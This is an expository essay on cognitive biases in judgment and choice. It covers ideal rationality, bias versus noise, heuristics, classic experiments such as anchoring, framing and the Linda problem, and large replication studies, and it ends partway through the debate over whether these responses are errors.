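# Cognitive biases as products of human mental design, and what they do to inferences about preferences

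## Ideal rationality, random error and bias

A cognitive bias is a departure from a standard of rationality that recurs in the same direction under the same conditions. For example, people who judge distance by eye tend to overestimate how far away a hill is on hazy days. Since the 1970s, psychologists and economists have described dozens of such patterns in estimates of probability, forecasts, and choices about money and risk. They disagree about where the patterns come from. Some see them as accidents of human mental design, much as the blind spot in vision is an accident of the eye's anatomy. Others argue that any mind with little time and memory would do well to behave in roughly this way. Some critics deny that many of the responses are errors at all.

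The dispute matters in practice because economists infer what people want from what they buy, and most people do the same with their friends. If a bias shapes those choices, the inferences can be wrong in the same direction every time. Both the dispute and the problem of inference depend on the standard of rationality and on the difference between bias, which pushes errors in one direction, and random error.

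### What an ideal agent would do

Ideal rationality is the standard that logic, probability theory and expected utility set for an agent with no limits on reasoning. It requires consistent beliefs, a rule for changing them when evidence arrives, and a rule for choosing.

An ideal agent never holds two beliefs that contradict each other, and it believes everything that follows from its other beliefs. Most beliefs come in degrees, though, and for these the laws of probability do the work of logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes them as constraints on how degrees of confidence must fit together. Two of them are

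$$P(\text{not } A) = 1 - P(A), \qquad P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(A).$$

Someone who is 70% confident of rain tomorrow must therefore be 30% confident of a dry day, and cannot be more than 70% confident of rain and wind together. A person who breaks these laws may accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, which philosophers call a Dutch book. Suppose someone is 70% confident of rain and 40% confident of a dry day, and so pays 70 cents for a ticket worth €1 if it rains and 40 cents for a ticket worth €1 if it stays dry. The two tickets cost €1.10 and exactly one of them pays out, so the person loses 10 cents whatever the weather.

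Bayes' rule covers the arrival of evidence:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}.$$

Here $P(H)$ is the agent's confidence in a hypothesis before seeing the evidence $E$, $P(E \mid H)$ is the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true, and $P(H \mid E)$ is the confidence the agent should have afterwards. The arithmetic is easier in odds. The agent's odds on the hypothesis after seeing the evidence should equal the odds before, multiplied by how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

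*Judgment under uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an urn in which two thirds of the balls are one colour and one third are another. Red and white are equally likely to be the majority, so the odds start at 1 to 1. Drawing a red ball is twice as probable from a mostly red urn as from a mostly white one, so each red ball doubles the odds that the urn is mostly red, and each white ball halves them. Four reds and one white leave three net doublings, which gives odds of 8 to 1, or a probability of about 89%. Twelve reds and eight whites leave four, which gives 16 to 1, or about 94%. The second sample is stronger evidence, although most people feel that the first one is.

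Choice needs two more terms. A preference is a ranking: a person who prefers tea to coffee ranks tea above coffee. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that outcomes higher in the ranking get higher numbers. When the outcomes are uncertain, an ideal agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the utility of each possible outcome $x_i$ weighted by its probability $p_i$:

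$$V = \sum_i p_i\, u(x_i).$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* illustrates this with a gamble that loses €10 or wins €20 with equal probability. For a person whose utility is simply the number of euros, the gamble is worth ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the value falls to ⅔ × (−10) + ⅓ × 20 = 0, so this person should prefer the first gamble.

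The utility numbers are derived from a person's preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. The preferences must rank every pair of options and must not run in a circle. A person who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water must also prefer tea to water. No option may be infinitely better than another. Mixing the same alternative into two options must not reverse the preference between them, so someone who prefers tea to coffee must also prefer a coin toss between tea and water to one between coffee and water. A person who wants tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday does not violate these conditions, which apply only to preferences at a single time.

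The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the normative theory as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside the question of which desires are appropriate. For example, a second person might assign a utility of −10 to losing €10 but only 8 to winning €20. The even gamble is then worth −1 to her, against 0 for leaving it alone, so she declines it and is exactly as rational as the person who accepts. An observer who sees only her refusal cannot tell whether it reflects her utilities or a mistake.

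### A standard that nobody meets

No economist or philosopher supposes that people satisfy all this exactly. Even consistency alone is impossible, since an agent who believed everything that followed from its beliefs would know every theorem of mathematics whose axioms it accepted. The statistician Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the modern theory, pointed out in the 1960s that a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He concluded that "some departures from theory are inevitable, and some even laudable".

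A standard of ideal rationality is useful even though nobody meets it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to the axioms of arithmetic. A teacher needs those axioms, at least implicitly, to say that a child's sum is wrong, and a psychologist needs them even to say that the child was trying to add. This is true even though nobody teaches addition by reciting the axioms or thinks they describe what goes on in a child's head. Expected utility plays the same role for choices. It is a normative theory, which means that it sets the standard for judging them. A descriptive theory describes what people do, and a prescriptive theory is used to advise particular people, given their abilities, on how to do better.

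The rules of decision theory are more disputed than the rules of addition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four serious challenges to the claim that expected utility captures all rational preferences: infinite values, goods that cannot easily be compared, probabilities too vague to be single numbers, and aversion to risk. The requirement that an agent rank every pair of options is especially hard to defend as a principle of reason. Some people cannot rank a career in music against one in medicine, and they are not obviously making a mistake. The standard of ideal rationality is therefore more secure for logic and probability than for choice.

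### Errors with a direction and errors without one

People can fall short of the standard without being biased. Suppose Anna and Ben are guessing the weight of sacks that each weigh exactly 100 kg. Anna always guesses 110 kg, while Ben guesses 90 or 110 kg at random, equally often. Both are always 10 kg off. If we square each error, so that overestimates and underestimates count alike, and take the average, both score 100.

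Statisticians call this score the mean squared error, and it splits exactly into two parts:

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is the average estimate minus the true value. Variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average. It measures what psychologists call noise, which is error that varies without direction and so tends to cancel over many judgments. The mean squared error is exactly the squared bias plus the variance. This is because each error is the difference between the estimate and the judge's average, plus the difference between that average and the truth. Squaring this sum gives the square of each difference plus a cross term, which averages to zero because deviations from an average always do.

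Anna's error is all bias and Ben's is all noise. Averaging several guesses from each person reveals this difference, which a single guess cannot, because the average of $n$ independent guesses has the same bias as one guess but $1/n$ of the variance.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 110 every time | 90 or 110 at random |
| Bias | +10 | 0 |
| Variance | 0 | 100 |
| Mean squared error, one guess | 100 | 100 |
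| Mean squared error, average of 4 guesses | 100 | 25 |
| Mean squared error, average of 100 guesses | 100 | 1 |

After a hundred guesses, Ben's average is typically within about a kilogram of the truth, while Anna's is still 110 kilograms. More guesses from Anna only make an observer more certain of the wrong number.

This limits the accuracy of crowds. The average of many independent guesses is very accurate if the errors scatter evenly around the truth, but *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) stresses that ordinary people do not guess like that. Even so, a biased crowd's average can be better than a single member's guess. If every member had Anna's bias and Ben's scatter, a single member would score 200 and the average of a very large crowd would score close to 100, which is no better than Anna. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, found something similar in data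 from an earlier experiment on sports betting, where the bettors were biased and their average was not particularly accurate but still beat the individuals.

A crowd's accuracy depends on the bias that its members share. If half of a group guess 10 kg too high and half guess 10 kg too low, every member is biased but the group's average is right. A bias peculiar to one person therefore counts as noise at the level of the group. Averaging does not remove a shared bias, and contact between members can make it worse. *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants revised their estimates in response to evidence and to signals from their peers. Groups that started with a stronger shared bias made larger errors in all three conditions. Their members also gave more weight to their peers' signals, which reinforced the shared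 error.

Kahneman told Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* that he suspected noise does more damage than bias in many situations. At one insurance company, for example, executives expected their underwriters to differ by about 10% when pricing the same risk, but the actual figure was around 55%. Measuring this variation required only comparing several people's judgments of the same case, not knowing the correct price. Bias is harder to establish because it requires a correct answer to compare against. To show that Anna overestimates a sack's weight, someone has to weigh the sack, and there is no comparable way to measure what a person really prefers.

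In the same conversation Kahneman said that one can recognise bias, unlike noise, in a single decision, as when an employer turns down a woman because she is a woman. That is true only when the cause is visible, since a single guess of 110 kg could be Anna's or Ben's. The remark reflects a second use of the word "bias", for the psychological mechanism behind the errors as well as for their average. The two uses are related because people who notice a consistent error tend to look for its cause. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, illustrate this with a team at a shooting arcade whose shots all land close together, away from the bull's-eye. Anyone watching can predict roughly where the team's next shot will land, and will start to wonder whether the rifle's sights are bent.

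### Rules that usually work

Biases in human judgment often come from heuristics, simple rules for judging or choosing that often work. Tversky and Kahneman introduce the idea with the perception of distance. The more sharply a person sees an object, the closer it appears. This rule is partly valid, since in any one scene distant things look more blurred than near ones. But clarity also depends on haze, so people who rely on it overestimate distances when visibility is poor and underestimate them when the air is unusually clear.

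A cognitive bias is an error that recurs in one direction *under the same conditions*, namely when the cue that a rule relies on does not indicate what it normally does. The conditions matter because, over a year of hazy and clear days, the rule's overestimates and underestimates might cancel, so it could look unbiased on average even though sorting the days by visibility would reveal the bias.

Errors of this sort can reveal how a person makes judgments. If someone overestimates distances in haze and underestimates them in clear air, they are almost certainly relying on clarity, whereas consistently correct estimates could come from many methods. Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) similarly traces errors about probability to three heuristics. People judge whether something belongs to a class by how much it resembles a typical member (representativeness). They judge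 how common something is by how easily examples come to mind (availability). And they estimate a quantity by starting from an available number and adjusting it (anchoring). All three save effort and usually work well.

A biased rule can even be the better one to use. Someone who guesses 105 kg for every sack has a mean squared error of 25, which is lower than Ben's, so their guess is the better one to use for a single sack. Someone who can average many guesses will do better with Ben's. Much of the later argument over biases is about whether human heuristics have this kind of advantage.

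### From Simon to Tversky and Kahneman

The "economic man" of mid-century theory came close to the ideal agent. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon described him as having impressively complete knowledge of his circumstances, stable preferences, and enough skill in computation to find the best available course of action. Simon saw no evidence that real people perform such computations in choices of any complexity. He wanted to replace economic man with an agent whose rationality fitted the information and computing power that living creatures have, an idea he soon called "bounded rationality".

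Simon's main proposal, satisficing, was that people look for an option that is good enough and then stop. For example, a man selling a house decides that $15,000 is acceptable. As offers arrive one at a time, he takes the first that reaches that price, without working out the whole range of offers that might have followed. In chess, this can save a lot of effort. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle game, eight by each player, allow about $10^{24}$ legal variations. In the two positions he tried, a player looking only for a line that led to a clearly won position needed to examine fewer than a hundred.

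Simon at first kept expected utility as the standard of perfect rationality and asked how limited creatures cope without reaching it. Tversky and Kahneman also kept the standard, at least for probability, but focused on where people fall short of it. They posed problems with answers that anyone could calculate, and looked for mistakes that most people made in the same direction. The programme grew quickly, and by April 1983 more than 420 publications had cited their 1974 paper (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983, *This Week's Citation Classic*). Researchers extended the approach to management and medicine, and the catalogue of biases lengthened. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* mentions one list with 53 entries.

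## Experiments that show errors with a fixed pattern

For most questions about people or the future, nobody knows the right answer, so bias can't be measured against it. Psychologists get around this by asking two groups the same question with one detail changed. If the detail should change the answer but doesn't, or shouldn't but does, at least one group is wrong on average, even if nobody knows which. Three of the four experiments below use this method.

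### Four experiments

Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment in which people read short personality sketches and judged how likely each person was to be an engineer rather than a lawyer. The sketches supposedly came at random from a group of 100 professionals. Some participants learned that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others that it held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Suppose a sketch is $L$ times more probable for an engineer than for a lawyer. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it belongs to an engineer are $\frac{70}{30}L$ for people who heard "70 engineers" and $\frac{30}{70}L$ for people who heard "30 engineers". Dividing one by the other removes $L$:

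$$\frac{(70/30)\,L}{(30/70)\,L} = \left(\frac{7}{3}\right)^2 \approx 5.44.$$

The odds should therefore differ by a factor of 5.44 for every sketch. If a sketch is twice as probable for an engineer, the right answers are 82% and 46%. But the two groups of participants gave almost the same probabilities.

The participants understood the proportions, because when asked about someone with no sketch, they correctly answered 70% or 30%. But when they were given a sketch, they ignored the proportions even if the sketch was useless. "Dick" was a married man of 30 with no children, able, motivated and popular with his colleagues, which tells a reader nothing about whether he is an engineer. Both groups put the probability at 50%, which was 20 points too low for those told there were 70 engineers and 20 points too high for those told there were 30. People make both errors because they ignore the base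 rate, which is how common something is before any evidence about the particular case.

The hospital problem has a right answer. A town has a large hospital with about 45 births a day and a small one with about 15. Over a year, each records the days on which more than 60% of the babies are boys. Which hospital records more such days? The small one does, because small samples tend to stray further from the average. If boys and girls are equally likely, the chance of at least 10 boys in 15 births is about 15%, and the chance of at least 28 in 45 is about 7%. That makes roughly 55 such days a year at the small hospital and 25 at the large one. Of the 95 undergraduates who answered, 21 chose the small hospital, 21 chose the large one and 53 said that the numbers would be about the same. Random guessing would have spread the answers evenly, but more than half of the students made the same mistake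 of treating sample size as irrelevant.

Tversky and Kahneman tested anchoring by spinning a wheel of fortune in front of participants. They asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate of that percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people whose wheel stopped at 10, and 45 among people whose wheel stopped at 65. The number on the wheel was irrelevant to the question, but the median estimates differed by 20 points, a little over a third of the 55-point gap between the two numbers.

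People can also supply an anchor themselves. Two groups of high-school students each had five seconds to estimate a product written on the blackboard. The median estimate was 2,250 for those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 512 for those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Anyone who multiplies the first few numbers and extrapolates starts much too low, and starts even lower if the small numbers come first.

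The disease problem, from 1981, concerns a choice rather than an estimate. In the version described in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014), participants choose between two programmes for an outbreak that will probably kill 600 people. The first has a certain result, which some participants read as "200 people will be saved" and others as "400 people will die". The second is a gamble with a one-third chance that everybody lives and a two-thirds chance that all 600 die, so it also saves 200 people on average. Participants tend to choose the certain result when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

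Either choice can be rational, but an ideal agent's choice would not depend on the wording. Choosing differently because the same outcomes are described differently is called a framing effect.

An error can follow a fixed pattern and still change sign. Tversky and Kahneman showed this with 24 quantities, such as the distance by air from New Delhi to Peking. They asked one group to name values so extreme that the truth had only a 10% chance of lying beyond them. The truth lay beyond them 24% of the time, so this group was overconfident. They then gave the group's median values to other people and asked how likely the truth was to lie beyond each one. These people's average estimate was 34%, but the real figure was 26%, so they were underconfident.

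The suggested explanation is that everybody adjusts too little, but from different starting points. People asked to name an extreme value start from a best guess and do not move far enough from it. People asked to name a probability start from even odds and stay too close to them. An observer who knows how the experimenter asked the question can predict which way the answers will lean.

### Repeating the experiments on new people

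Most of the early experiments used small groups, often of students. Tversky and Kahneman had reason to know the danger of this, because they had found that even experienced research psychologists expected small samples to resemble the population closely. The psychologists they studied trusted results from small samples too much and greatly overestimated how often such results would repeat.

In 2013 Klein, Ratliff and colleagues had 36 teams run the same short experiments, mostly in laboratories but sometimes online, on 6,344 people in all. The experiments covered 13 effects, including the disease problem and four anchoring questions about the distance from San Francisco to New York, the population of Chicago, the height of Everest and the number of babies born each day in the United States.

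Ten of the 13 effects replicated consistently, including framing, anchoring and a version of the gambler's fallacy in which people who see a man roll three sixes guess that he has been rolling for longer than if they had seen two sixes and a three. The evidence was weak for one effect, the claim that imagining contact with another ethnic group reduces prejudice. Two effects failed to replicate. A glimpse of the American flag did not make people more conservative, and a faint picture of banknotes did not make them more supportive of the existing social order. The errors of estimation and choice replicated much better than these three effects, which all concern the influence of a passing cue on people's attitudes.

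A larger project, *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello, O'Donnell and a large team, 2018), had more mixed results. It tested 28 published findings on 15,305 people in 125 samples. Only 15 of the findings (54%) reappeared in the original direction with statistical significance, and 14 passed a stricter test.

Some of the effects that failed to replicate had looked very much like cognitive biases. In one experiment, 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When the prize was certain, 35% chose the kiss. When they had only a 1% chance of getting whichever prize they chose, 70% did. This suggested that feelings count for more when an outcome is unlikely. *Many Labs 2* repeated the experiment with 7,218 people and found a small difference in the opposite direction: 51% chose the kiss when the prize was certain and 47% when it was unlikely. Another experiment, on 41 people,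 had suggested that a font that is hard to read makes people reason more carefully. In the replication, people who read the difficult font solved no more logic problems than the other participants.

The original result about the kiss was barely statistically significant. The plausible values for the difference between the two conditions ranged from almost zero to 1.74 standard deviations, so the effect could have been huge or practically nonexistent. This may be another case of psychologists trusting a small sample too much.

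Each finding in a catalogue of biases needs its own evidence of reliability, and anchoring and the disease problem have it. But when thirty-six teams all use the same story about a disease, their results can establish only that this story changes people's choices, not that every change of wording does, or that it does so by the same amount.

### How many people have the bias

An experiment that compares two groups can't show that any particular person contradicted themselves. In the disease problem, each person reads only one version. Suppose 60% of people choose the certain result when they read about lives saved and 40% do when they read about deaths. If people were randomly assigned to the versions, the wording must be able to change the choices of at least 20% of them. The other 80% may have views that no wording would change. The share affected could also be larger than 20%, if some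 people move in the opposite direction and offset part of the effect.

To find out how common a bias is, researchers have to put both versions to the same people. A large replication of prospect theory did something close to this. Prospect theory is Kahneman and Tversky's account, from 1979, of how people choose between risky options. It says that people think in terms of gains and losses rather than total wealth, and that they give small probabilities too much weight. Much of the evidence consists of pairs of choices that no ideal agent would combine. Suppose someone prefers €3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of €4,000, but also prefers a 20% chance of €4,000 to a 25% chance of €3,000. Taking the utility of winning nothing as zero, these preferences imply

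$$u(3000) > 0.8\,u(4000) \quad\text{and}\quad 0.2\,u(4000) > 0.25\,u(3000).$$

Multiplying both sides of the second inequality by four gives $0.8\,u(4000) > u(3000)$, which contradicts the first. The usual explanation is that people place extra value on certainty, which only the sure €3,000 offers.

Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, had 4,098 people answer the same 17 choices from the original 1979 study. The choices formed 13 pairs, each testing for a particular departure from expected utility. Twelve of the 13 departures appeared in the combined data, but when each choice was analysed separately in each country, 77% of the effects were smaller than in 1979.

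They also looked at the pairs of answers that individuals gave. Prospect theory could account for 91% of these and expected utility for about 44%. This comparison favors prospect theory, because the researchers counted every pair that fits expected utility as fitting prospect theory too. A better test looks only at the pairs that violate expected utility. About 47% of all pairs did so in the direction that prospect theory predicts, and about 9% did so in the opposite direction. If people had stable preferences and made occasional errors, equally often on each question, the two figures should be about the same. The ratio of about five to one is therefore strong evidence of bias rather than noise.

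It is also evidence that, for any given bias, many people do not have it. On a typical pair, more than four answers in ten were consistent with expected utility. People most often showed five of the predicted departures from it. Ruggeri and colleagues compare this with a study by Millroth and colleagues, who looked for nine such departures in a sample from a single country. There the most common number was two, and nobody showed all nine. Three quarters of that sample were poor with numbers, which may explain part of the difference.

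### Other countries

Ruggeri and colleagues collected their data in 19 countries and 13 languages and changed only the currency and the amounts. Five of the six effects they tested appeared in every country. The sixth, the reflection effect, appeared in 73% of the tests. It is the tendency to avoid risk when choosing between gains and to seek it when choosing between losses. In one of the pairs of choices that didn't show the effect, people were split about evenly over the gamble whether it involved gains or losses, so they had no preference to reverse.

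The results varied less by country than by question. The share of individual choices that matched the 1979 result ranged from 69% to 94% across countries, and from 15% to 100% across questions. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues also found that the size of most effects depended little on whether the sample came from the United States or whether the experiment was run online. Klein and colleagues later found little difference between samples from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies and samples from societies that fit this description less well.

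There are two reasons for caution. First, the people in these samples were more alike than their nationalities suggest. The median age in the study of prospect theory was 29, and two thirds of the participants had been to university. A student in Santiago may have more in common with a student in Vienna than with a farmer in Chile. Second, an effect can have the same direction everywhere but differ in size. Ruggeri and colleagues found that answers to every one of their questions varied more between countries than chance would explain. Anlló, Bavard and colleagues call choices based on descriptions "more permeable to cultural factors" in *Comparing experience and description based economic preferences across 11 countries*. Most of the choices discussed here are of this kind, since people make them by reading about the options rather than by trying them out.

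One experiment in *Many Labs 2* suggests that a single habit of mind can produce opposite answers in different places. Participants saw a map of an imaginary city and marked where a rich or a poor person might live. Americans placed the rich person further north than the poor one, and people in Hong Kong placed the rich person further south. Wealth is more often in the north in American cities and in the south in Hong Kong, so both groups apparently judged an unknown city by the ones they knew. A researcher who recorded only the direction of the answers would conclude that the two populations think differently, when they may differ only in what they have seen.

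### When the answer is worth a month's income

Economists have often suspected that people make these mistakes because nothing depends on the answer. Tversky and Kahneman had already found that paying for accuracy did not reduce the effect of the wheel, but the sums in such experiments are usually small. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, used much larger ones. They offered 1,236 students in Nairobi a bonus for a correct answer. Each student's bonus was randomly set at either 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30), a normal payment in a laboratory, or 13,000 shillings, more than the median participant's monthly income. Whether a student received it depended on their answer to one of the two bonus questions, picked at random.

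One task tested for neglect of base rates by asking for the chance that a woman with a positive screening test has breast cancer. In the task, 1% of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer, and the test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. Out of every 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of these test positive, as do about 95 of the 990 others. So about 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, or 7.8%. Most people give a much higher figure. Enke and colleagues asked for a probability in one version of the task, and in another they gave the counts of women and added a diagram.

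A second task tested reasoning about a rule. Four cards show a 3, an 8, green and brown, and a friend claims that every card with an even number on one side is green on the other. Participants choose which cards to turn over to test the claim. Only the 8 and the brown card can disprove it, but many people turn over the green one. In a version with the same logic, participants have to stop anyone under 18 from drinking alcohol. The cards show two drinks, beer and a soft drink, and two ages, 16 and 25. The ones to check are the beer and the 16.

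The third task was the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. In one question, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 shillings more than the ball. The ball costs 5 shillings, but the tempting answer is 10.

Students who could win the large bonus tried harder. They spent 39% longer on the questions on average, but their answers barely improved:

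| Task | Correct with the small bonus | Change with the large bonus (percentage points) | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 38% | +9.9 | 35% |
| Base rates, as probabilities | 11% | −2.7 | 47% |
| Base rates, as counts with a diagram | 25% | +7.5 | 52% |
| Cards with numbers and colours | 19% | −4.8 | 30% |
| Cards with drinks and ages | 59% | +2.8 | 28% |

Only the improvement on the Cognitive Reflection Test was too large to be easily explained by chance. Anchoring also stayed about the same. The anchor was about 20 or about 80, based on the last digit of the student's phone number and the year of birth. For each extra point on the anchor, estimates rose by 0.49 points with the small bonus and 0.51 with the large one.

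These results surprised people in the field. Enke and colleagues asked 68 experimental economists and Harvard students to predict them, and on average the respondents expected the large bonus to improve performance by about a quarter.

The sample was large enough to make the lack of improvement informative, though more so for some tasks than others. Enke and colleagues can rule out a gain of more than about four points on the abstract versions of the base-rate and card tasks, but they cannot rule out a gain of 14 to 18 points on the more familiar versions.

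The most likely reason is that effort does not help someone who has no method. Someone who doubts that the ball costs 10 shillings can check by adding up the prices, but two more minutes of thought may bring a person no closer to 7.8% if they have never learned how to combine a base rate with a test result. Across all the tasks, an extra minute was associated with only about one percentage point more correct answers. How the experimenters presented the problem made a far bigger difference than money. At the same small bonus, changing the numbers and colours to drinks and ages raised the success rate from 19% to 59%.

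Two things limit this result. The students worked alone and had at most 100 minutes, whereas someone about to buy a house can wait a week and ask a friend who understands mortgages. Enke and colleagues also deliberately chose tasks with a correct answer, so their results do not show whether offering a month's income would weaken framing effects such as the one in the disease problem. They point out that higher stakes often change behaviour a great deal in strategic games and in tasks that depend on people's preferences.

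### Practice, training and knowing about the bias

Few people work out that small samples vary more than large ones, even though everyone sees thousands of both over a lifetime. Tversky and Kahneman found this surprising, and their explanation is that people do not sort their experiences in the way that would reveal the rule. For example, the average length of a word varies more from line to line than from page to page, but readers don't notice because they don't keep track of it. Similarly, a forecaster who is right only half of the time when she feels 90% sure could discover this by collecting all her 90% forecasts and counting how many were right, but hardly anyone does this.

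People can even learn the wrong lesson from experience. Some experienced flight instructors told the researchers that praise after a very smooth landing was usually followed by a worse one, while harsh criticism after a rough landing was usually followed by a better one. They concluded that criticism works and praise does harm, but the same pattern would appear if the quality of each landing were as random as the roll of a die. The roll after a six is lower five times out of six, and the roll after a one is higher just as often, whatever the instructor says. An instructor who praised sixes and criticized ones would therefore usually see the results he expected. Real landings depend on skill as well as luck, which weakens the effect but does not remove it.

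Training in statistics helps with simple problems. Tversky and Kahneman report that people who know statistics well do not commit the gambler's fallacy, the belief that black is "due" after a long run of red, but make similar mistakes when they answer more complicated problems by intuition. Knowing about a bias seems to help even less. Ruggeri and colleagues checked whether their participants had heard of loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. Those who had heard of it were slightly less likely to choose as prospect theory predicts on two of the 13 pairs, and no different on the other 11.

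A bias in someone's first impression need not end up in their decision. In a 1973 report for the US Office of Naval Research, an early version of their famous paper, Tversky and Kahneman wrote that a hill on a clear day looks closer than it is, even to someone who knows why, but that person can allow for the effect and pack more water for the climb. They thought people could learn to correct their judgments of probability in the same way, by recognising when intuition goes wrong.

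How well practice with feedback corrects such errors is the least settled of these questions. A proper test would give people the same kind of problem dozens of times and tell them the right answer after each attempt. The large replications were not designed for this, and Enke's students answered only two questions on each bias. The errors plainly persist through ordinary life and a good deal of education, but this doesn't show that they would persist through a hundred rounds of practice with prompt feedback.

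### Which parts of the pattern are fixed

The direction of the average error is the most stable part of the pattern. It has held in new samples and in many countries for anchoring and most of the effects behind prospect theory. It has also held for anchoring and the neglect of base rates when a month's income was at stake. The size of the error varies much more. It differs between countries, and it was usually smaller in the replications of prospect theory than in the original study. In some tasks, presenting the problem in a more familiar way removes much of the error.

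Not everyone shows these biases every time. A quarter of Enke's students solved the base-rate problem when they saw counts and a diagram, and many of Ruggeri's participants chose consistently on any given pair. If a crowd has just seen the number 65, we can predict with some confidence that its average estimate will be too close to 65, but we can be much less confident that any one member's estimate will be.

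## The dispute over whether these responses are errors

An experiment records only what people answer. To conclude from the answers that people reason badly, a psychologist needs four premises:

1. A particular norm, such as a law of probability, applies to the task.
2. The participants understand the task as the experimenter does.
3. Their answers violate the norm.
4. The violation comes from how they reason and is not a slip.

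Critics have mostly attacked the first two, and much of the fighting has been over a single puzzle about a woman called Linda.

### The Linda problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, gave students a short description of Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students then ranked eight statements about her from most to least probable, including "Linda is a bank teller" and "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement".

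Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second statement cannot be more probable than the first. Psychologists call this law of probability the conjunction rule. But 89% of the students ranked the feminist bank teller higher, as did 85% of a group of doctoral students in decision science, who had taken several advanced courses in probability and statistics.

Tversky and Kahneman expected people to notice the rule once it was easier to see, and they tried a series of increasingly obvious versions:

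| Version | Participants | Broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rank eight statements, no training in statistics | 88 | 89% |
| Rank eight statements, doctoral students in decision science | 32 | 85% |
| Choose between the two statements | 142 | 85% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 119 | 82% |
| Rate each, with "whether or not" she is a feminist added to "bank teller" | 75 | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on, for $10 | 60 | 56% |
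| Rate each from 1 to 9, graduate students with several statistics courses | 64 | 36% |

If the rule applies and people read the statements literally, these answers certainly violate it. Each person judged both statements, so the contradictions are within individuals' own answers. People choosing at random between two statements would break the rule about half the time, far less than the observed 85%. The bet result is weaker, because random choice could easily produce 56% in a group of 60. It shows that many people overlooked the better bet, but not that anything drew them to the worse one.

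### Whether the conjunction rule is the right norm

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen doubted that any experiment could show people to be irrational. His argument in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981) begins with how philosophers establish norms of reasoning. Since these norms cannot be measured, philosophers propose a principle, compare it with what people find compelling in particular cases, and adjust it until the two fit. Human intuition is therefore the evidence for the norm. It is also the evidence for what people are able to do when they reason, so Cohen concluded that a correct account of the norm must agree with a correct account of human ability.

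Cohen relied on the distinction in linguistics between competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, and performance, what the speaker says, including when tired or distracted. A person who loses track of a long sentence still knows the grammar. Cohen thought that wrong answers in experiments were similar failures of performance, unless they came from a lack of education or from an experimenter who had chosen the wrong norm.

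One difficulty with Cohen's argument is that intuitions conflict. Some people still find the gambler's fallacy convincing after thinking about it. If their considered intuitions set the norm, they are reasoning well, but if only experts' intuitions count, ordinary people can fall short of the norm. The argument also gives little help with the Linda problem. Tversky and Kahneman point out that the conjunction rule holds even in Cohen's own alternative to standard probability theory.

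The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (1991) objected for a different reason, claiming that most of the so-called errors do not violate probability theory. Many statisticians define a probability as a frequency over a long run of cases, such as the share of tosses that land heads. Linda is one person, who either is or is not a bank teller. On this definition, probability theory does not apply to the question of how likely she is to be one, so no answer can violate it.

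A ticket that pays $10 if Linda is a bank teller pays whenever a $10 ticket on "feminist bank teller" does, and also pays if she is a bank teller but not a feminist. Choosing the second ticket is therefore a mistake whatever "probability" means. A strict frequentist can refuse to assign a numerical probability to a claim about Linda, but the conjunction rule does not need one.

People also break the rule when the question is about frequencies. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had a heart attack. The second figure cannot be larger, but 65% of the students gave a larger one.

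Gigerenzer's objection is stronger when the supposed norm requires a particular number for a particular person. Suppose that 2% of people with a positive test have a disease. We can say that a doctor should be 2% confident that a particular patient has it only after deciding that the patient resembles a random member of the tested population, and a patient who came in because she felt ill does not.

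### What people take "probable" to mean

Even if the rule applies, participants may have been sensibly answering a different question. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, point out that in ordinary speech "probable" can also mean plausible or believable. They draw on the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that listeners assume what they are told is relevant. If an experimenter describes Linda at length, people will suppose they are meant to use the description. They don't need it to see that all feminist bank tellers are bank tellers, so they may take "probable" in one of its other senses.

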